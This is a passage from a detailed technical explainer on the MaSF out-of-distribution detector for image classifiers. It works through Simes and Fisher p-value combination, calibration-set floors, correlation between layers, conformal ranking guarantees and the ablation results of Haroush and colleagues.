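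The Simes test can reject only if many channels are at the floor together. If k channels are at the floor, the corresponding product is 512/(501k). This is 0.051 for 20 channels and 0.049 for 21, so at least 21 channels must reach the floor for a value of 0.05 or less. Correctly doubled two-sided p-values have a floor of 2/501 and require 41 channels. The table shows how the one-sided requirement for a 512-channel layer changes with the size of the calibration set.

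| Calibration images per class | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest Bonferroni value | Channels needed at the floor for a Simes value of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0020 | 1 (capped) | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.51 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 10,239 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 |

With n calibration images, the smallest possible channel p-value is 1/(n + 1). Channels at this floor are enough for the Simes test to reject at level α if they make up at least 1/(α(n + 1)) of the layer. With 500 images and a level of 5%, this share is about 4% for a layer of any width, so testing a random subset of the channels would not lower it. A single channel at the floor is enough only in a layer of 25 channels or fewer.

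Simes is less sensitive to sparse evidence than its usual description suggests when channel p-values cannot fall below 1/501. With continuous p-values and many independent channels, the smallest p-value alone accounts for about 4.9 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms. The floor prevents all of these rejections in a 512-channel layer. A normal image would have about one channel at the floor in each tail on average, and if the channels were independent, it would almost never have the 21 needed for rejection at that value. The layer's nominal 5% test would therefore flag almost no normal images, but it would also miss OOD images with only a few extremely abnormal channels.

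The floor affects the values MaSF passes to the Fisher test in the same way, even though MaSF does not test layers individually at the 5% level. If one channel responds far more strongly than it did to any calibration image and the other 511 behave normally, that channel's product is 1.02. This is too large to be the minimum, so the layer looks ordinary.

The problem should therefore be worst for data sets with many classes and few images in each. Haroush and colleagues attribute MaSF's weaker results on CIFAR-100 to the imbalance between channels and images. When the OOD images were house numbers, MaSF detected 99.0% of them with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and 89.7% with one trained on CIFAR-100, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes and is harder to classify. On the other two OOD data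 sets in the comparison, the detection rate was only 1.5 and 2.3 points lower for CIFAR-100. Those images probably disturb many channels at once, so the floor matters less.

Collecting more images per class or calibrating several classes together would lower the floor. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into groups of ten would provide 5,000 images per group and reduce the requirement from 21 channels to 3, if the detector kept the extreme values of the whole group. But merging would lose some of the sensitivity gained by comparing an image only with its predicted class.

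## Combining the layers with the Fisher test

After the Simes test has merged the channels, each layer has one value between 0 and 1, and a small value means that the layer's channels look abnormal. MaSF combines these values with the Fisher statistic. For L layers with values p₁ to p_L, it is

T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

A layer with a value of 1 adds nothing to T. A value of 0.1 adds 4.6, and each further tenfold decrease adds another 4.6, so a value of 0.01 adds 9.2. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the layer values, so T is large when that product is small.

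### The distribution of T for normal images

Suppose a layer's value p is uniform between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be under the null hypothesis. Its term −2 ln p exceeds t exactly when p is below e^(−t/2), which happens with probability e^(−t/2). The term therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. This is the same as the chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. When independent chi-square variables are added, their degrees of freedom also add. So for L independent layers, the sum T has a chi-square distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, a mean of 2L and a variance of 4L.

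The combined p-value then has a simple formula:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/2) × [1 + (t/2) + (t/2)²/2! + … + (t/2)^(L−1)/(L−1)!]

For two layers whose p-values have the product q, the combined p-value reduces to q(1 − ln q). Two p-values of 0.06 are not significant at the 5% level on their own, but their product is 0.0036 and their combined p-value is 0.024. The product alone would overstate the evidence, because even two unremarkable p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while their combined p-value is 0.60.

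MaSF's layer values are neither exactly uniform nor independent, so MaSF does not use this formula for its final p-value. The formula is still a good guide to which patterns of evidence T is sensitive to.

### Sparse and dense evidence

The table shows two sets of values for a network with eight layers. The Fisher test rejects at the 5% level if T is at least 26.3, the threshold for 16 degrees of freedom.

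| Evidence | Layer values | Simes value | Fisher statistic | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.001, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.008 | 23.2 | 0.109 |
| Dense | 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20 | 0.19 | 32.8 | 0.008 |

In the sparse set, the layer with a p-value of 0.001 contributes 13.8 to the Fisher statistic. The other seven contribute 9.4 in total, less than the average of 14 for seven normal layers, which offsets part of the evidence. With those seven p-values fixed, Fisher would reject only if the smallest fell to about 0.0002. Simes rejects if the smallest is at most 0.05/8, or about 0.006, regardless of the other p-values.

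In the dense set, Simes cannot reject at the 5% level. It multiplies every p-value by at least 1, so its result can never be lower than the smallest p-value, which is 0.08 here. Fisher does much better because layers that are not individually significant can still add evidence. A normal layer contributes 2 to T on average, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.37, so any layer with a lower p-value contributes more than the normal average. Eight independent layers are enough for rejection if each has a p-value of 0.19. With 20 layers, a p-value of 0.25 in each is enough, and with 100 layers, 0.31 is enough.

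Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, cite a 1973 result that Fisher's rule is asymptotically optimal when the evidence is equally strong in every test. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) cautions that Fisher's power in finite samples can be poor if only some of the tests carry evidence. For a normal image, each layer's term in Fisher's sum is exponential with mean 2. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy's derivation implies that Fisher is the most powerful test if the layers are independent and the terms for an OOD image are all exponential with the same larger mean.

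At the other extreme, *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes the smallest p-value as the optimal statistic for very sparse evidence. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider using it very difficult to justify in practice. In the case where they can prove it optimal, the remaining p-values must be uniform between the smallest one and 1, which makes the tests depend on one another in an odd way.

A similar contrast appears in *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024), which converts the scores of 14 whole OOD detectors into p-values and combines them, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On images from 64 unfamiliar categories, 12 of the 14 detectors had similar AUROCs, between 77.4% and 82.7%. Fisher reached 84.3% and Simes 83.0%. On textures, three detectors exceeded 97% and the other 11 ranged from 82.7% to 92.5%. Simes was slightly ahead there, with 97.0% against Fisher's 96.4%.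 These results fit the dense and sparse patterns only loosely, because a detector's AUROC does not show how the 14 p-values of a single image are spread.

### Layers that carry no evidence

Haroush and colleagues point out that adding uninformative tests weakens both rules. Each additional layer increases the factor that multiplies the smallest p-value in the Simes test and adds random variation to T in the Fisher test. For independent layers, the standard deviation of T is 2√L, so it grows from 5.7 for 8 layers to 17.9 for 80, while the contribution of the informative layers stays the same.

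Suppose one layer has a p-value of 0.001 and every other layer contributes its usual average of 2 to T. The Fisher test then rejects at the 5% level in networks of up to 10 layers, and the Simes test in networks of up to 50. If instead five layers have a p-value of 0.1, Fisher rejects with up to eight more layers that each contribute 2. Simes does not reject even without the extra layers, because all five p-values are above 0.05.

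A finite calibration set makes the Fisher step even less sensitive to a single abnormal layer. With 500 calibration images per class, neither a channel p-value nor a layer's Simes value can be below 1/501, so one layer can contribute at most 12.4 to T. In a network of 30 independent layers, the 5% threshold is 79.1. If 29 layers contribute 2 each and the last contributes the maximum, T is only 70.4, and the test does not flag the image. If two layers contributed the maximum, T would be 80.9, just enough to flag it.

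Haroush and colleagues include every convolutional and fully connected layer, with equal weights in the standard version of MaSF, because it is hard to know in advance which layers to leave out. They expect the early layers to be uninformative when OOD images closely resemble the training data, since those layers detect basic features that both kinds of image share. For other OOD images, the early layers may provide much of the evidence.

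### What correlation does to the Fisher statistic

All layers process the same image, and each works on the output of earlier ones, so their values tend to be small together. This does not affect the mean of T, but it raises the variance. If every pair of log terms has correlation ρ, then

variance of T = 4L × [1 + (L − 1)ρ]

For 20 independent layers, T has a mean of 40 and a variance of 80. If the pairwise correlation is 0.5, the mean is still 40 but the variance is 840. The standard deviation rises from 8.9 to 29.0, so high values of T become much more common among normal images, and the chi-square threshold of 55.8 is too low.

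Brown proposed a correction in 1975. It approximates T by c times a chi-square variable with f degrees of freedom, where c and f give the right mean and variance. A variable of this kind has mean cf and variance 2c²f, as *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* explains. Solving for the two unknowns gives

c = variance / (2 × mean)

f = 2 × mean² / variance

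In the example, c is 840/80 = 10.5 and f is 3,200/840, or about 3.8. The 5% threshold for a chi-square variable with 3.8 degrees of freedom is about 9.18, so the threshold for T is about 10.5 × 9.18 = 96.4. With the threshold of 55.8, the detector would flag about 24% of normal images under the same approximation.

Since L independent layers give 2L degrees of freedom, f/2 can be used as an effective number of independent layers. In the example it is 1.9. If the correlations all equal ρ, it is L/[1 + (L − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a network with 1,000 layers would have an effective number below two.

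In the extreme case, all 20 layers have the same p-value. T is then 20 times a single term, and Brown's formulas give c = 20 and f = 2, which is exactly right. The correct threshold is 119.8. With the threshold for independent layers, 55.8, the Fisher test would reject whenever the shared p-value was 0.25 or less, flagging a quarter of normal images. The Simes test would keep its 5% false-alarm rate, as it does for identical channels. Fisher's false-alarm rate rises less when there are fewer tests, reaching 9.3% for two identical ones. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) simulated two positively correlated tests and found that Fisher exceeded its nominal 5% rate, while Brown's correction restored it even under strong dependence.

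Brown's correction requires the covariances of the log terms. Zhang and Wu list approximate formulas for these covariances when the p-values come from jointly normal statistics. If two statistics have a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give a correlation between the log terms of about 0.45 for one-sided tests and about 0.25 for two-sided tests. In two-sided tests, the correlation between the log terms cannot be negative, because statistics that move in opposite directions still become extreme together. MaSF's channel p-values are two-sided, so an image that raises activations in one layer and lowers them in the next can make both layers look abnormal.

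The Simes values of real layers do not come from normal statistics, so it is safer to estimate their covariances from data. *Combining dependent P-values with an empirical adaptation of Brown's method* (Poole, Gibbs and colleagues, 2016) adapts Brown's method in this way for gene expression data, where it outperformed the ordinary Fisher test. However, Brown's approximation can be inaccurate for very small p-values even with the exact variance. Zhang and Wu found that it produces too many false alarms at levels below 5%, especially for two-sided tests, because matching the mean and variance does not guarantee an accurate tail. They obtained better results by also using the skewness and kurtosis, which describe the distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails.

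Brown's correction would not change MaSF's decisions. Dadalto and colleagues note that it only rescales the statistic, so the images' scores would stay in the same order, as they do with Hommel's factor in the Simes step. MaSF does not account for correlation when it computes T, which Dadalto and colleagues criticise, but its final calibration does account for it when setting the threshold.

Correlation between layers can reduce MaSF's power. Suppose an OOD image gives each of 20 layers a p-value of 0.135, so that T is 80, twice its normal mean. The detector would flag this image if the layers were independent, where the threshold is 55.8, but not if their correlation were 0.5, where the threshold is 96.4. To be flagged in the correlated network, an image with the same p-value in every layer would need that value to be about 0.09 or less, compared with 0.25 if the layers were independent.

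### Correlation in ResNet and DenseNet

Haroush and colleagues mapped the correlations between layers in the two kinds of network they tested. In ResNet-34, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so information can skip the layers in the block. DenseNet joins each layer's output to its input and passes both to later layers, so an early feature can reach many later layers directly.

In both networks, consecutive layers and layers linked by skip connections were strongly correlated, and the correlations grew stronger towards the end of the network. In ResNet-34 they weakened quickly with distance, but in DenseNet even distant layers remained correlated. Haroush and colleagues concluded from the ResNet-34 correlation maps for CIFAR-100 and house numbers that the pattern depends mainly on the network, not on the data set. It is less clear whether it also depends on the test statistic,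 because they write in their appendix both that it does not and that the correlation "does vary greatly" between statistics. The second statement may be missing a "not".

Haroush and colleagues suggest that the persistent correlations explain why MaSF performs worse on DenseNet. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MaSF detected an average of 97.7% of OOD images with ResNet and 95.2% with DenseNet. The rate was higher with ResNet in all nine combinations of training data and OOD data, but in most of them the difference was about two percentage points or less. The largest difference was for networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, where MaSF detected 98.0% with ResNet and 86.8% with DenseNet.

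The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. MaSF seems to have a specific problem with DenseNet, because GRAM, a detector that checks relationships between channels against the ranges observed in training, averaged 94.8% on ResNet and 95.1% on DenseNet. However, GRAM also adds up abnormality over all the layers, so correlated layers should increase the variance of its score too. For correlation to explain the difference, it would have to affect MaSF's layer values more than GRAM's, and Haroush and colleagues do not compare its effect on the two.

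### Grouping layers to reduce the variance

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to drop some of the correlated layers, but those may be the layers that respond to a particular kind of OOD image. Haroush and colleagues instead tried keeping all the layers and using hierarchical clustering to group weakly correlated ones together. They applied the Fisher test within each group, where the layers were closer to independent, and then the Simes test, which tolerates positive correlation better, across the groups. This improved the results only marginally, and they did not publish the figures.

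A simple example shows why the gain might be small. Suppose a network has 20 layers made up of five independent sets of four identical layers. We can split them into four groups, each with one layer from every set, so that the five layers within a group are independent. All four groups have the same Fisher p-value, so the Simes test returns that value. The Fisher statistic over all 20 layers is exactly four times the statistic of one group, so it ranks the images in the same order. Once both methods are calibrated on normal images, they detect the same OOD images.

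Grouping could help more when the redundancy is uneven. If 16 of the 20 layers were copies of one another and the other four were independent, the ordinary Fisher statistic would give the repeated layer 16 times the weight of each of the others. A milder form of this probably happens in real networks, where late layers are more strongly correlated and the evidence they share therefore gets extra weight. That extra weight would make it easier to detect OOD images that mainly disturb the late layers and harder to detect those that mainly disturb the early ones.

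Haroush and colleagues also suggest future work on whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations. Zhang and Wu warn that removing correlations from the input statistics often weakens the signal too, which reduces power against many alternatives.

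## Calibrating the combined statistic

The Fisher statistic T is not yet a p-value, because correlation between channels and between layers changes its distribution for normal images. Brown's correction estimates that distribution from covariances, and some merging rules stay valid under any dependence. MaSF measures the distribution directly on held-out images, which are in-distribution images that played no part in training the network. The detector computes T for n held-out images of the class under test, computes it in the same way for the new image, and ranks the new value among them:

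p = (1 + number of held-out values at or above T) / (n + 1)

Suppose a network has three layers, and their Simes values for a new photograph are 0.008, 0.194 and 0.5. The Fisher statistic is −2 × (ln 0.008 + ln 0.194 + ln 0.5) = 14.3. If 3 of 199 held-out photographs have a statistic at least this large, the p-value is 4/200 = 0.02, and a 5% test flags the photograph.

The chi-square formula for three independent layers gives 0.026, which is close. If the layers were strongly correlated, perhaps 15 of the 199 would reach 14.3. The ranking would then give 16/200 = 0.08, while the chi-square formula would still give 0.026.

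### Why dependence cannot raise the false-alarm rate

If the new image is normal, its statistic and the n held-out statistics are n + 1 exchangeable numbers, so reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For a whole number k, we call one of these numbers extreme if at most k of the n + 1, itself included, are at least as large. At most k numbers can be extreme, because they are all at least as large as the smallest extreme one. By exchangeability, each number is equally likely to be extreme, so the new image's statistic is extreme with probability at most k/(n + 1). This happens exactly when p is at most k/(n + 1). With 199 held-out images and a 5% test, k is 10 and the false-alarm rate is at most 10/200. Ties between statistics can only lower this rate.

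The argument does not depend on how the detector computes T, as long as the computation is fixed before the detector uses the held-out images. It holds even if some channels are copies of others and the Simes values are far from uniform. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses a stronger version of this fact for whole batches of new inputs. If there are no ties, the ranks of normal inputs have the same joint distribution as the ranks of random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the data and score.

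Haroush and colleagues criticise an earlier detector for omitting this step. The detector computed a p-value for each layer from the nearest training images and combined these p-values with classical tests. Because it ignored the dependence between layers, its output was not a valid p-value.

Dependence can still reduce the detection rate, which the ranking does not guarantee. A detector that returned a random number for every image would also have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would flag only 5% of OOD images. Magesh and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without some knowledge of the OOD inputs to expect.

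### The printed formula

The algorithm that Haroush and colleagues print returns a slightly different number. It subtracts from 1 the fraction (1 + number of held-out values at or below T) / (n + 1), which leaves

number of held-out values above T / (n + 1)

This omits the new image from the count, as the printed formula for a channel's upper tail does. In the three-layer example, it gives 3/200 = 0.015 if none of the three values is a tie. It gives zero for an image whose statistic exceeds every held-out value.

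Without ties, the printed formula raises the false-alarm rate by at most 1/(n + 1) above the nominal level. With 199 held-out images, a 5% test flags 5.5% of normal images, and with 800 it flags 5.1%. The error is more serious at strict levels. With 199 images, a 0.1% test flags 0.5% of normal images, while the correct formula never flags any image at that level because its smallest possible p-value is 1/200. Ties make the printed formula worse because all images that share the highest statistic get a p-value of zero.

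The two formulas give the ends of an interval that statisticians use to make rank-based p-values exact. In the example, it runs from 0.015 to 0.02. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) studies p-values drawn at random from this interval. For normal inputs, such a p-value is exactly uniform, even with ties. Deng and Fu also prove that a p-value is invalid if it never exceeds an exactly uniform one and is sometimes smaller. The printed formula always returns the lower end of the interval, so it cannot be valid.

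Random draws let a test reject at levels below 1/(n + 1), but the same photograph may then pass on one run and fail on the next. Deng and Fu show that randomising does not generally make up for a small calibration set.

### Training images and held-out images

MaSF estimates its channel distributions from the images used to train the network, which distorts the distributions. Suppose a class has 500 training images. The training image with the weakest response in a channel gets a lower-tail fraction of 2/501, because the count of responses at or below its own includes itself. A new image with a weaker response than all 500 gets 1/501. New normal images get this lower fraction in some channels by chance, but a training image never can. Training may also have fitted the weights to peculiarities of the training images, which would make their responses look more typical than those of new images.

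If the detector ranked a new image's Fisher statistic among those of training images, new normal images would tend to look unusual, and the false-alarm rate could exceed its nominal level. Held-out images avoid this problem because they are also new to the network. Their channel p-values are distorted in the same way as those of a new normal image, so the n + 1 statistics remain exchangeable. Using training images for the channel step also saves held-out data, because that step has to estimate thousands of distributions with finely resolved tails, while the last step needs only one distribution per class.

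The harm from using training images in the last step varies. Lee and colleagues rank detected objects against objects from the images that trained their object detector. They prove that the false-alarm rate exceeds its nominal level by at most δ, the largest gap in the abnormal tail between the distributions of new normal scores and reference scores. On validation images, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group of boxes and was statistically significant in only 2 of 31 groups. This is reassuring for their detector, but an excess of 5.2 points would double the false-alarm rate of a 5% test.

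### Testing every class

The ranking gives one p-value for each class. Haroush and colleagues prove a separate result for each of their two null hypotheses. The first is that the image comes from some known class, and the test rejects this hypothesis if the largest class p-value is at most α.

To prove that this test is valid, suppose the image is a normal photograph of a dog. Its statistic for the dog class is exchangeable with those of the held-out dog images, so its dog p-value is at most α with probability at most α. The largest p-value is at least as large as the dog p-value, so it can be at most α only if the dog p-value is too. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α. The detector does not need the image's true label or a correction for the number of classes, because it flags an image only when the p-values for all classes are at most α.

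This test has to compute the Fisher statistic once per class, and it is conservative. Suppose the network labels a kettle "cat", and the kettle's p-value is 0.02 for cats, 0.31 for snakes and below 0.01 for the other eight animals. The test accepts the kettle because the largest p-value is 0.31, although a test of the cat class alone would flag it.

### Testing only the predicted class

MaSF tests only the predicted class, so it compares a misclassified image with the wrong calibration set. Let a be the network's accuracy on normal images. Haroush and colleagues split the false-alarm rate into two parts:

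P(flag) = P(flag, given a correct label) × a + P(flag, given a wrong label) × (1 − a)

They bound the first conditional probability by α and the second by 1, which gives

P(flag) ≤ α × a + (1 − a)

At α = 0.05 and an accuracy of 95%, the bound is 0.0475 + 0.05 = 0.0975.

The bound on the first probability needs an extra assumption because the calibration set for dogs contains all held-out dogs, including those the network mislabels. The ranking argument therefore limits the share of all dogs with a dog p-value of at most 0.05, but not the share among correctly labelled dogs. If none of the mislabelled 5% had a dog p-value that low, the share among the other 95% could be as high as 5.26%. Without the extra assumption, the bound is α + (1 − a), or 0.10 in the example. The difference is small, and the assumption is plausible because a mislabelled dog probably looks less typical of dogs than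 a correctly labelled one.

Both bounds are too loose to give a useful guarantee unless the network is very accurate. With 95% accuracy, no positive α brings either bound down to 5%. With 98% accuracy, the first bound equals 5% at α = 0.031.

A better solution is to group the held-out images by the label the network gives them instead of by their true class. A normal image labelled "cat" is then exchangeable with the held-out images labelled "cat", some of which are dogs, and the false-alarm rate is at most α however accurate the network is. Lee and colleagues use the same principle when they group boxes by size, which, like the predicted label, is known at test time. However, the calibration set for cats now includes some dogs with large statistics, so the test flags fewer mislabelled images and probably somewhat fewer OOD images.

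### The validity experiment

To check the theory, Haroush and colleagues split the held-out images of CIFAR-10 and of the house-number data set SVHN, using 800 images per class to calibrate the final statistic and 200 to check the resulting p-values. They left out CIFAR-100 because it has too few held-out images.

In a plot of the p-values' quantiles against those of a uniform distribution, the points lay close to the straight diagonal line expected if the p-values are uniform, so the test flagged about the right share of normal images at every level. Ten classes with 200 images each give 2,000 p-values, and the standard error of an observed 5% false-alarm rate is then about half a percentage point. The plot therefore would not reveal an excess in the false-alarm rate as small as the printed formula's, which is about 0.1 points with 800 images.

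For the main benchmark results, Haroush and colleagues instead estimated all the distributions, including the final one, on the training images, to match the protocol of competing methods. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. In most cases, the p-values of normal images were still roughly uniform or larger. With ResNet-34 they were too small, though not in the tails, which determine the result of a 5% test.

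The published detection rates remain meaningful despite this, because the benchmark sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of the in-distribution test images exceed it, rather than using the nominal level. The properly calibrated version also detected almost the same share of OOD images, with both versions averaging 98.1% over the 12 combinations they share. However, the benchmark does not show that an operator who sets the threshold in advance will get the intended false-alarm rate. Only the smaller experiment provides evidence of this, and it does not cover CIFAR-100.

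### What one calibration set guarantees

In the ranking argument, the held-out images are random, so the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. A particular set may by chance contain too few images with large statistics, and the detector will then raise too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses that set.

Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate across randomly drawn calibration sets, a result due to Vovk. If the statistic is continuous, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration images and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 199 images and α = 0.05, ℓ is 10, so the rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

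A stricter cut-off can protect against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* describes a search for the largest ℓ that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The detector then flags an image if its p-value is at most ℓ/(n + 1). With 199 calibration images, ℓ falls from 10 to 6 and the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.03. The detector would still flag the photograph in the three-layer example, which has a p-value of 0.02. The table shows how both results depend on the size of the calibration set when the target is 5%.

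| Calibration images | False-alarm rate that one set in ten exceeds, with a cut-off of 0.05 | Cut-off that keeps the rate at or below 5% for nine sets in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8% | 0.020 |
| 199 | 7.0% | 0.030 |
| 800 | 6.0% | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 5.4% | 0.046 |

MaSF uses a separate calibration set for each class, so random errors in the classes' false-alarm rates partly cancel out in the overall rate. The rates for individual classes vary more. With ten classes and 800 images per class, there is a 65% chance that at least one class has a false-alarm rate above 6.0%.

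The cut-offs in the table apply to a single level chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every level at once, for at least 90% of calibration sets. This stronger guarantee reduces power. With 1,000 calibration images, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. Haroush and colleagues mention this option but don't use it, because their ordinary p-values were conservative on the one validation set they used.

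Magesh and colleagues object that the guarantee for MaSF holds only on average. For their own detector, they prove a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, provided the set is large enough. In their experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed below the theoretical limit for both networks and both data sets. However, they took their 5,000 calibration images from the training data, so the theorem strictly applies only if the network did not train on those images.

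When an operator screens many images against one calibration set, an unlucky set affects all of their p-values together. Bates and colleagues show that this can invalidate the Fisher test when it combines the p-values of many inputs to check whether a batch contains any OOD input. With three new inputs for every calibration example, a nominal 5% test of a large, entirely normal batch gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. MaSF is not affected because it applies the Fisher test to the layers of one image and does not use the chi-square threshold. For batches, Song and colleagues provide an upper limit on the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. This limit holds with a chosen probability for all thresholds at once, so the operator can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

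### When normal images change

Exchangeability fails if normal images change after calibration. Suppose a new camera lens slightly softens the images, and 12% of normal ones now have a Fisher statistic above the old 5% threshold. The false-alarm rate is then 12%, however many images the operator used for calibration. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that data collected over time or across space often violate exchangeability even without such a change, because neighbouring observations resemble one another. For example, 800 video frames from one sunny afternoon provide little information about normal frames on a rainy morning.

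Even without drift, the false-alarm rate can differ widely between kinds of normal input. On a data set of driving scenes, Lee and colleagues tested a single 5% threshold for all detected objects. It flagged 0% to 36.6% of normal objects, depending on their size and whether they touched the edge of the picture. Calibrating each of these groups separately narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%. MaSF calibrates each class separately, but if 2% of the calibration images show night scenes, the detector could flag most normal night scenes and still meet its 5% target.

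If conditions change, the operator can restore the guarantee by collecting new normal images and repeating only the final ranking. The channel distributions can stay the same because the guarantee does not depend on their accuracy, but outdated ones may reduce power.

Calibration images collected in the field may include unnoticed OOD inputs. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the test too cautious. If 10 of 199 calibration images were OOD and had the ten largest statistics, any new image with a statistic below those ten would have a p-value of at least 11/200 = 0.055 and would not be flagged at the 5% level. Contamination can raise the false-alarm rate only if the hidden OOD images tend to have smaller statistics than normal ones, which would mean the detector was already failing on them.

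## Why Simes for channels and Fisher for layers

The final calibration controls the false-alarm rate whichever combination rules come before it, so the reason to choose Simes and Fisher must be how many OOD images they catch. Haroush and colleagues tested every combination of three choices: the maximum or the mean for each channel, Simes or Fisher over the channels of a layer, and Simes or Fisher over the layers. They averaged the detection rate at 5% false alarms over 18 cases. Each case pairs a ResNet-34 or DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers with one of three OOD data sets. These are TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), LSUN (photographs of scenes), and either house numbers or, for networks trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10.

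### The eight combinations

The table shows the average detection rates when the maximum summarises each channel.

| | Fisher over layers | Simes over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Simes over channels | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Fisher over channels | 95.3% | 90.1% |

With the mean, Simes over channels and Fisher over layers was again the best pairing, at 91.1%, and the reverse was the worst, at 80.1%. The other two pairings were between 85% and 90%.

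The benefit of each rule depends on the other. Using Simes instead of Fisher over channels raises the detection rate by 1.1 points when Fisher combines the layers and by 5.2 points when Simes does. Using Fisher instead of Simes over layers gives the same two gains, 1.1 points when Simes combines the channels and 5.2 points when Fisher does. The results are therefore strong evidence against using Fisher over channels with Simes over layers, but much weaker evidence for MaSF over its two closest alternatives. MaSF misses 3.6% of OOD images, compared with 4.7% for those alternatives, and its detection rate has a standard deviation of 4.7 points across the 18 cases.

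Haroush and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with the final statistic calibrated on held-out images. They included only the 12 cases without CIFAR-100 and always used Fisher over layers.

| Channel summary and rule | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, Simes | 98.1% | 3.5 | 87.1% |
| Maximum, Fisher | 97.3% | 4.0 | 85.5% |
| Mean, Simes | 92.6% | 10.1 | 61.6% |
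| Mean, Fisher | 91.9% | 10.0 | 62.1% |

With the maximum, Simes was ahead of Fisher in ten cases, level in one and 0.2 points behind in one. Its largest lead was 2.7 points, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on TinyImageNet. This consistency is more persuasive than the average gap of 0.8 points, although the 12 cases involve only four trained networks and are not independent. There was little room for a larger gap because MaSF detected more than 97% of OOD images in 11 of the 12 cases.

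With the mean, Simes did better in eight cases and worse in two. In both exceptions, the network was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### A choice made on the test benchmark

Haroush and colleagues chose the MaSF configuration on the same 18 cases they used to report its performance. The best of eight combinations will usually look somewhat better on the data used to select it than on new data. The maximum beat the mean by at least 5.3 points for every pair of rules, which is unlikely to be luck, but luck could account for part of a 1.1-point lead. The held-out version does not rule this out, because it replaces the normal images used for calibration but keeps the same OOD data sets. Haroush and colleagues also tested MaSF on many other OOD data sets, but they did not test the other seven combinations on them.

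The benchmark may also favour some rules over others. Its TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures are resized copies, and resizing can change fine texture across a whole picture. That would probably disturb many channels in many layers slightly, and Fisher detects that kind of evidence well. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected 98.2% of the resized LSUN pictures but only 59.9% of cropped ones. The eight combinations might therefore rank differently on OOD images without this change in texture.

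### One layer or all layers

Combining layers with Fisher's test makes sense if an OOD image disturbs most of the network a little. Haroush and colleagues tested this indirectly by running MaSF on a single layer at each of three positions near the end of the network. The best position, just before the final average pooling, gave a detection rate of 64.7%, compared with 96.4% when all layers were combined. The single-layer rate had a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so a single late layer worked well for some kinds of OOD image and poorly for others.

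The experiment shows that testing only the end of the network misses a lot of evidence. It does not show that the evidence is spread evenly over the layers, because an early layer alone might have done much better. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) measured the detection error at the residual layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Layer 13, an early one, had the lowest error for all four OOD data sets tested, including TinyImageNet, LSUN and house numbers. The paper attributes this to early features describing the data distribution in general, while late features describe particular classes.

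If one early layer carried most of the evidence, Simes should do better than Fisher at combining the layer p-values. Fisher does better in the ablation, which suggests that several layers contribute, but its lead is small when Simes combines the channels. Running MaSF separately on each layer would show how widely the evidence is spread.

Haroush and colleagues also varied the layer weights in the Fisher statistic, giving the final layer a fixed share of the total and dividing the rest equally among the other layers. Shares of 5% and 10% raised the average detection rate slightly, to 96.7% and 96.8%, while a share of 25% lowered it to 94.2%. But when the OOD images closely resembled the training data, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 received CIFAR-100 photographs or the reverse, raising the share from 5% to 25% increased the average detection rate from 17.3% to 23.2%. The final layer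 is apparently more useful for such images, so equal weights are a compromise between kinds of OOD input.

### Random subsets of channels

Haroush and colleagues attribute Simes's advantage across channels to evidence that is either sparse or strongly correlated within a layer. Another of their experiments casts doubt on the sparsity explanation. To save computation, they used only a random subset of each layer's channels. They kept the subset fixed for calibration and testing, and averaged the results over five draws.

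| Share of channels kept | Average detection rate | Standard deviation | Lowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5% | 6.7 | 78.5% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 6.1 | 80.8% |
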